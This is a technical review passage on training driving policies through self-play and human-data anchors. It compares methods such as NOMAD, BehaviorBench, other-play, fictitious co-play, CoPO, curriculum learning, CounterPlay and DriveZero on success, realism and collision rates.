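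NOMAD uses no recorded movements from Singapore, but it does estimate traffic density from recordings made there. The map has no speed limits, so NOMAD uses the fastest starting speed in each recorded scene instead. Moderate errors in the density estimate made little difference, but large ones lowered the success rate.

The table gives results on 800 other recorded scenes in Singapore, with the policy driving every moving vehicle.

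| Policy | Goals reached | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned from Boston | 42.3% | 0.679 |
| Cloned from Singapore | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| Self-play in Singapore without an anchor | about 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD, most realistic version | 87.3% | 0.770 |
| NOMAD, most successful version | 94.3% | 0.757 |
| Recorded drivers' rounded actions | 88.3% | 0.806 |

The two NOMAD rows are the ends of a series of policies saved during training. As training went on, success rose and realism fell slightly, and the researchers kept every policy that no other beat on both measures. They suggest that developers choose among these according to need. A developer without local recordings can take the most successful policy, giving up only about 0.013 in realism. Developers can also adjust the weight of the KL penalty, since a larger weight gives more realism but fewer arrivals. The researchers used a weight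 of 0.08 for every pair of cities, and the method also worked when transferring from Singapore to Boston and to Pittsburgh.

Most of the improvement came from cars staying on the road. Episodes in which a car left it fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, while those with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Likewise, the map features of the realism score rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87, while the interaction features hardly changed. The speed and acceleration features fell from about 0.51 to 0.42, so the cars' motion became less human as they adapted, although it stayed more human than in self-play without an anchor.

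### Whether local customs can transfer

NOMAD transfers driving conventions that the map encodes. The Boston clone drifted to the right in Singapore and drove head-on into oncoming cars, but after self-play on Singapore's map it kept left. Driving on the wrong side explains little of the clone's original failure in Singapore, though. Mirroring Singapore's map so that traffic kept right raised its success rate only from 42.3% to 44.0%, compared with 55.8% in Boston. Narrower lanes and differently shaped junctions apparently mattered more.

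Training on a city's map does not by itself teach a policy the city's traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues trained self-play cars on a map of Tartu without human driving data, and the cars ignored stop signs. An anchor trained on driving data from a city with the same rule might teach the policy to stop, provided the policy can observe the sign.

Unwritten customs are harder, and the anchor may get in the way. Suppose drivers in Singapore usually let merging cars in, while drivers in Boston, where the anchor's data comes from, do not. Both habits get everyone to their goals, so the reward is nearly the same for each, and the KL penalty would push self-play agents in Singapore towards the Boston habit. The paper lists local driving culture as a limitation.

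Their experiments include few situations where such manners would be visible. The generated scenes had a median of four vehicles, typically 124 metres from their nearest neighbour, compared with 27 metres in the recorded test scenes. Policies from five separate training runs drove together as well as copies of one policy did, but all five started from the same Boston clone, so this is weak evidence of compatibility with drivers in Singapore. NOMAD's success rate fell when the other cars replayed real Singapore drivers. The researchers attribute this to those drivers not following the conventions of self-play.

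A policy trained with 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore did only modestly better than NOMAD. Either local habits matter little there or the realism score misses them, since it doesn't directly measure horns, signals or courtesy gestures. A useful next experiment would add half an hour of local driving to the foreign anchor and test the result at busy merges.

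## Overfitting to training partners and how to vary them

A policy overfits to its training partners when its driving depends on how those particular partners react. NOMAD's cars did worse among recorded Singapore drivers than among copies of themselves. Anchoring the policy to one cloned from human driving reduces this overfitting. Developers can also vary the policy's training partners or the situations it trains in, and several of these methods use no human driving data.

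### One planner in eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench, a set of driving tests, to measure how much a planner's results depend on the traffic around it. The planner drives one car in one of eight kinds of traffic. Four are IDM cars, copies of a plain self-play policy, SMART and log replay. The other four use a reward-conditioned self-play policy that drives aggressively, normally, cautiously or in a mixture of the three styles. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay their recorded movements.

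The scenes come from WOMD's validation set. The researchers drew 1,000 at random and picked another 1,000 for their interactivity. A scene ranks higher if more recorded paths cross the tested car's path, if the recorded driver spent longer within three seconds of a collision, and if the driver braked or steered sharply near others. Trips without a turn or a lane change count half. The planner's score in each scene is

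$$(1-C)\,(1-F)\,G\,\big(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{align}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}}\big).$$

$C$, $F$ and $G$ are each 0 or 1 and record whether the car had an at-fault collision, left the road and reached the goal. The other three terms range from 0 to 1 and measure comfort, facing along the lane and staying near its centre. A single failure makes the score zero, and a clean arrival can still score poorly. In one test among copies of itself, a self-play planner reached 97% of its goals but scored only 61 out of 100, because its ride was jerky and it wandered in its lane.

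The table gives average scores on the interactive scenes. The rule-based planner is PDM, which simulates 15 versions of IDM with different target speeds and follows the best one.

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play planner | Rule-based planner | Rules plus self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a self-play policy | 59 | 29 | 74 |
| SMART | 47 | 30 | 63 |
| Aggressive style | 46 | 21 | 53 |
| IDM | 45 | 24 | 57 |
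| Normal style | 43 | 14 | 47 |
| Mixture of styles | 43 | 13 | 45 |
| Cautious style | 40 | 8 | 39 |
| Recorded drivers | 37 | 21 | 52 |

The self-play planner scored 14 points lower in IDM traffic than among self-play cars. That drop overstates the overfitting, because PDM also scored five points lower in IDM traffic. The simulator removes cars that reach their goals, and self-play cars drive to theirs quickly, so they probably clear the road sooner.

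The collision rates are better evidence. The self-play planner caused collisions in 0.5% of interactive scenes among copies of itself, 4.0% among IDM cars and 4.6% among SMART cars. PDM's corresponding rates were 0.9%, 1.7% and 1.0%. The self-play planner's rate among recorded drivers was 21.2%, but BehaviorBench counts every contact with pedestrians or cyclists, who don't react to the car, as the tested car's fault.

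Distelzweig and colleagues then trained self-play policies for 100 billion steps, or about 317 years of driving, and tested saved versions along the way. When the policies drove among copies of themselves, the collision rate stayed close to zero throughout. Among IDM cars it was about ten times higher and did not fall steadily with more training. The gap was even wider when the reward included terms for comfort and lane-keeping.

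They also measured how human each kind of traffic looks, using the 2024 version of Waymo's realism score. These are the results on the interactive scenes, along with the part of the score that covers speed and acceleration:

| Traffic | Realism score | Speed and acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Reward-conditioned, three styles | 0.68–0.69 | 0.26–0.33 |
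| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Plain self-play | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Random actions | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Plain self-play scored lower than a formula for following the car ahead. The richer reward used for the three styles closed about a third of the gap to recorded driving.

The planner in the last column of the score table uses PDM unless all 15 of PDM's candidates would crash, leave the road or make no progress. In that case, it simulates the self-play policy's eight most probable actions for one second each, scores them with the benchmark's formula and carries out the best. This combination cut at-fault collisions in IDM traffic from 4.0% to 0.8%, and it beat the plain self-play planner everywhere except among cautious cars. Some of the gain is automatic because the planner chooses these actions with the same formula used to grade it. The combined planner still scored 17 points higher among self-play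 cars than among IDM cars.

### Why Gigaflow seemed to escape

Gigaflow's policy also trained only with copies of itself, yet it scored 93.8 among IDM cars on nuPlan's val14 scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues credit its reward conditioning, which gives each copy different reward weights, and note that it also needed a huge amount of training.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly test that explanation in *CounterPlay*. Before applying their own method, they trained a reward-conditioned policy for 100 billion steps with BehaviorBench's recipe. On the interactive scenes, this policy in its normal style scored 56 among recorded drivers, compared with 37 for the plain policy, and 59 among SMART cars, compared with 47. The gain was smaller among IDM cars, where it scored 49 and the plain policy scored 45.

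Part of this improvement is unrelated to partners, because the conditioned policy was trained with rewards for comfort and lane-keeping, which the score also counts. In IDM traffic, Distelzweig and colleagues found that a conditioned policy in the normal style had at-fault collisions in 3.7% of interactive scenes, about the same as the plain policy's 4.0%. So reward conditioning alone probably did not make Gigaflow safe among IDM cars.

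The choice of test explains more. A high score on val14 mostly shows good routine driving, since PDM scored 92.1 there even though it cannot change lanes. The plain self-play policy scored 67.2 on the same scenes. It avoided at-fault collisions in most of them but lost many points for jerky driving and short times to collision. Gigaflow's comfort term penalises jerky driving directly.

Scale remains a possible cause. Gigaflow's run covered about 30 times as much driving time as the 100-billion-step runs, with longer trips and some deliberately unreliable drivers. The long runs by Distelzweig and colleagues used policies without reward conditioning, so they cannot be used to judge the effect of varied partners over that much practice. Gigaflow's code is not public, but testing its policy on BehaviorBench's interactive scenes would be far more informative than another val14 score.

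### Partners who break ties differently

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues tested in Hanabi, removes arbitrary conventions by making them useless in training. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leave the consequences and rewards unchanged. In the ten-lever game, swapping two of the levers that give a reward of 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the lever that gives 0.9 is not.

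At the start of each episode, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent. Each agent then observes and acts in its own relabelled version of the game, and training otherwise continues as in self-play. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after relabelling, the agents maximise

$$J_{\text{OP}} = \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big].$$

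An agent that always pulls its third lever is now paired with partners whose third lever may be any of the nine, so its average reward is 1/9. The 0.9 lever gives 0.9 every time, so training settles on it. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too.

In the left/right game, the method gives the policy no reason to prefer either side. Suppose the policy keeps right with probability $p$. If the two cars see the same version of the road, they earn $(2p-1)^2$ on average. If one car's version is mirrored, they earn $-(2p-1)^2$. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected reward is zero for every $p$. On a real road, an agent trained this way could still watch which way the other car drifts and move the opposite way.

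Signs that do not affect the reward are a bigger problem. At the Tartu junctions, moving the yield line from the side road to the main road would change neither the cars' dynamics nor their rewards, so it counts as a symmetry. If the designer included this symmetry in training, an agent and its partner might see the line on different roads, and each would learn to ignore a sign that people rely on.

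Other-play assumes that the designer can list the symmetries, that the partners share one reward and that the partner also trained with other-play. Drivers share a reward only in part, since each would rather go first. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave out the shared background that lets two people pick the same meeting place, which includes much of what drivers know. The method makes agents robust to arbitrary choices, but it makes them behave more like people only where the structure of the game already points to what people do, as the literal meaning of a hint does in Hanabi.

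### Partners of different skill

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a fixed set of partners instead of copies of itself. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used it to train agents to play *Overcooked*. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seeds and saved each one three times: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. They then froze all 96 partners and trained a new agent to do well with a partner drawn at random from them.

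The different seeds provide different conventions, and the early versions provide clumsy partners at no extra cost. Because the partners never learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. The early versions turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game:

| Test partner | All three versions | Fully trained versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
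| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Varying the partners' network designs as well brought no further improvement.

In an online study with 114 participants, fictitious co-play scored significantly higher than both self-play and an agent trained with a clone of human players. Participants also preferred it as a partner. The clone learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, so the comparison does not show that human data are useless.

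Later work with real players found that human data still help. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) used a generative model that can produce many kinds of *Overcooked* partner to train a cooperating agent. This method beat fictitious co-play, and the version that also used data from human games did best. Simulated partners prepare an agent only for habits that at least one of them has. For example, one set of partners never learned any strategy involving tomatoes, and agents trained on it played poorly with people.

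Using different random seeds and early checkpoints seriously limits the variety of training partners in driving. Self-play policies tend to hurry, so 32 seeds would probably produce 32 hurried drivers. Their early checkpoints would drive erratically or stay still, unlike a hesitant person.

Wei and colleagues tried a small version of the idea by letting earlier versions of their policy drive some of the cars during another billion steps of training. The average score on the interactive scenes was 58.7, the same as after a billion more steps of ordinary self-play. The test was weak because all the partners came from one training run and the extra steps lengthened training by only 1%.

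### Partners who care about their neighbours

Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), which Zhenghao Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes what the drivers want. Each car has an angle $\varphi$ that sets how much it cares about the cars near it. If $r_i$ is the car's own reward and $\bar r_i$ is the average reward of its neighbours, the car learns from

$$r_i^{\text{C}} = \cos\varphi\; r_i + \sin\varphi\; \bar r_i.$$

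Each car has an angle that sets how its reward mixes its own gains with its neighbours'. A car at 0 degrees is selfish, one at 45 degrees weighs its neighbours equally with itself, and one at a negative angle gains from their losses. The program draws each car's angle from a bell curve. After training on the mixed rewards, it estimates how changing the curve's mean and spread would affect the total reward of all the cars, and adjusts the curve to raise that total.

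Suppose cutting in saves a driver time worth 0.03 and delays the only neighbour, the driver behind, by time worth 0.05. Cutting in is worthwhile only if $0.03\cos\varphi > 0.05\sin\varphi$, which means an angle below about 31 degrees, so a car with an angle of 45 degrees waits.

At the parked van, going first was worth 0.67 and waiting 0.55. For two cars with angles of 45 degrees, either order is equally good, because the two values add up to 1.22 both ways. Concern for neighbours therefore removes the incentive to push ahead but does not determine which car should go first.

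CoPO assumes that the neighbours' reward includes what they care about. With a reward only for arriving safely, a car would learn not to delay others but would have no reason to avoid startling them. CoPO also chooses the angle that suits the simulated traffic, which may differ from the angle people have. Traffic should be smoother among cars that trained together, but there is no guarantee that they will drive compatibly with drivers they did not train with.

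### Choosing which scenes to practise

Most recorded scenes are easy, and a policy gains little from repeating them. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, choose scenes by how much the policy can still learn from them. Their method, CL4AD, runs in GPUDrive. It begins with random scenes and gives each a score once all its cars have finished. It then mixes new scenes with old ones, and picks old scene $\theta$ with probability

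$$P(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{score}}(\theta) + \rho\,P_{\text{stale}}(\theta).$$

The first part favours scenes with high scores, and the second favours scenes that the program has not used recently, because their scores were computed with an older version of the policy.

One score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of cars in a scene that reach their goals. It is 0.25 when half the cars succeed and about 0.01 when 99% do, so the program concentrates on scenes that the policy can sometimes solve. Other scores estimate how far the policy falls short of its best possible reward or how far its cars stray from the recorded ones.

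With 1,000 training scenes, CL4AD reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than random scene selection, cutting training time by 77%. It needed over 55% fewer steps with 10,000 scenes and 72% fewer with 80,000. In the largest experiment, simply favouring crowded scenes worked equally well.

Koprulu and colleagues found that faster learning did not mean more human-like driving. Cars trained on randomly selected scenes scored higher on the map-related part of the realism score, although cars trained with the curriculum strayed less from the recorded positions. Even choosing the scenes where the policy differed most from people could not make it drive more like them, because the reward stayed the same and the policy only got more practice at arriving safely in those scenes.

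The method saves the most when a policy still has much to learn. Wei and colleagues adapted it for the last billion steps of their experiment, after 100 billion steps of ordinary training. It scored 58.8 on the interactive scenes, compared with 58.7 for continued self-play.

### Retrying failures in another style

CounterPlay goes back to moments before the policy's own failures. The starting policy, which Wei and colleagues had trained for 100 billion steps, failed mostly by hesitating. On the interactive scenes, it ran out of time in 23.1% of tests and caused a collision in 3.8%. The method works as follows:

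1. During self-play, save the complete state of the simulation every half second, including each car's memory and reward weights.
2. When a car crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time, look back over roughly the last six seconds at its value estimates, the reward it expected at each moment. If the highest was 0.8 and the value at failure was 0.2, restart from the last saved moment at which it was still at least 0.5.
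3. Run the scene again from there, once in the original style and once in each of five styles from cautious to aggressive. The other cars are copies of the policy and react.
4. Keep a retry only if the car arrives cleanly and no other car crashes or leaves the road when it otherwise would not have, or does so sooner.
5. Repeat the best retry with fresh random draws, and discard it if it fails.
6. Train the policy in its normal style to match the action probabilities from the successful retry, alongside ordinary self-play.

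About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those passed the second run. After a billion steps of this training, counting all the retries, the policy averaged 66.6 across the eight kinds of traffic on the interactive scenes, up from 58.5, and 75.9 on the random scenes, up from 66.8. On the interactive scenes, the gain over continued self-play was largest among recorded drivers, at 10.0 points, and smallest among cautious cars, at 5.7.

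Most of the improvement came from cases where the policy had waited too long. CounterPlay turned 45.9% of the interactive timeouts into clean arrivals, while ordinary self-play fixed 4.9%. Retries without a change of style raised the score only to 59.8. Continued self-play still had a slightly lower at-fault collision rate than CounterPlay, 2.2% against 2.6%, and both rates were down from 3.8%.

In its aggressive style, the unmodified starting policy scored 69.9, higher than the 66.6 of CounterPlay's policy in its normal style, but it also had a higher at-fault collision rate, at 4.4%. CounterPlay's policy in its aggressive style scored 73.6 with a collision rate of 1.9%. The method therefore does more than make the policy more aggressive, but the benchmark does favour aggressive driving. The goal is where the recorded driver ended up, so a car that pauses a second longer than that driver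 may run out of time and score zero.

The five styles come from hand-chosen reward weights, so the policy does not learn how a person would have resolved the standoff. Wei and colleagues also did not measure what happened to the surrounding cars in the final tests, so a planner would not lose points for forcing another car to brake hard.

They also trained for the same extra billion steps with a human-data penalty adapted from spiced self-play. The resulting policy scored 58.7 on the interactive scenes, no better than ordinary self-play, and 69.9 on the random ones, 1.7 points better. This is a poor test of the penalty because the studies that reported large gains applied it from early in training, before the policy's behavior had settled.

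### When self-play made no difference

*DriveZero*, a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, shows that a policy can learn to drive well without self-play. In its main training method, the policy controls a single car. The other vehicles replay their recordings in half of the simulated scenes and follow an IDM-like rule in the other half. A few cars ahead occasionally brake hard without warning. For comparison, the developers also trained self-play versions in which the policy drove up to ten more vehicles, with four IDM cars also in the scene.

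They tested every version on three sets of nuPlan scenes, each once with replayed traffic and once with IDM traffic. Averaged over the six tests, the policy trained as a single car scored 93.01, and the four self-play versions scored between 92.24 and 93.11. The best self-play version led by 0.18 points in replayed traffic and 0.03 in IDM traffic, too little to count as an advantage.

The single-car run simulated four times as many scenes at once as the self-play runs, for half as many updates, so it covered about twice as much scene time. But the self-play runs had up to eleven cars learning in each scene.

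The developers attribute the lack of a benefit to nuPlan's IDM traffic, which does not reward natural interaction. Half of their tests used replayed traffic, which does not reward it either. A better explanation for the results in both kinds of traffic may be that the single car trained in the same two kinds used in the tests. Self-play matched it even though it spent part of its training with partners that never appeared in them.

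*DriveZero* and BehaviorBench both seem to support the view that testing a planner in its training traffic cannot show how it would treat unfamiliar road users. *DriveZero*'s developers chose self-play for their small fleet of real cars because they expect learned drivers to respond more naturally than rule-based or recorded ones. They demonstrated the self-play policy on a crowded city road but did not report how the single-car version drove there. Testing both versions in BehaviorBench's other kinds of traffic would be a cheaper way to check that expectation than road tests.
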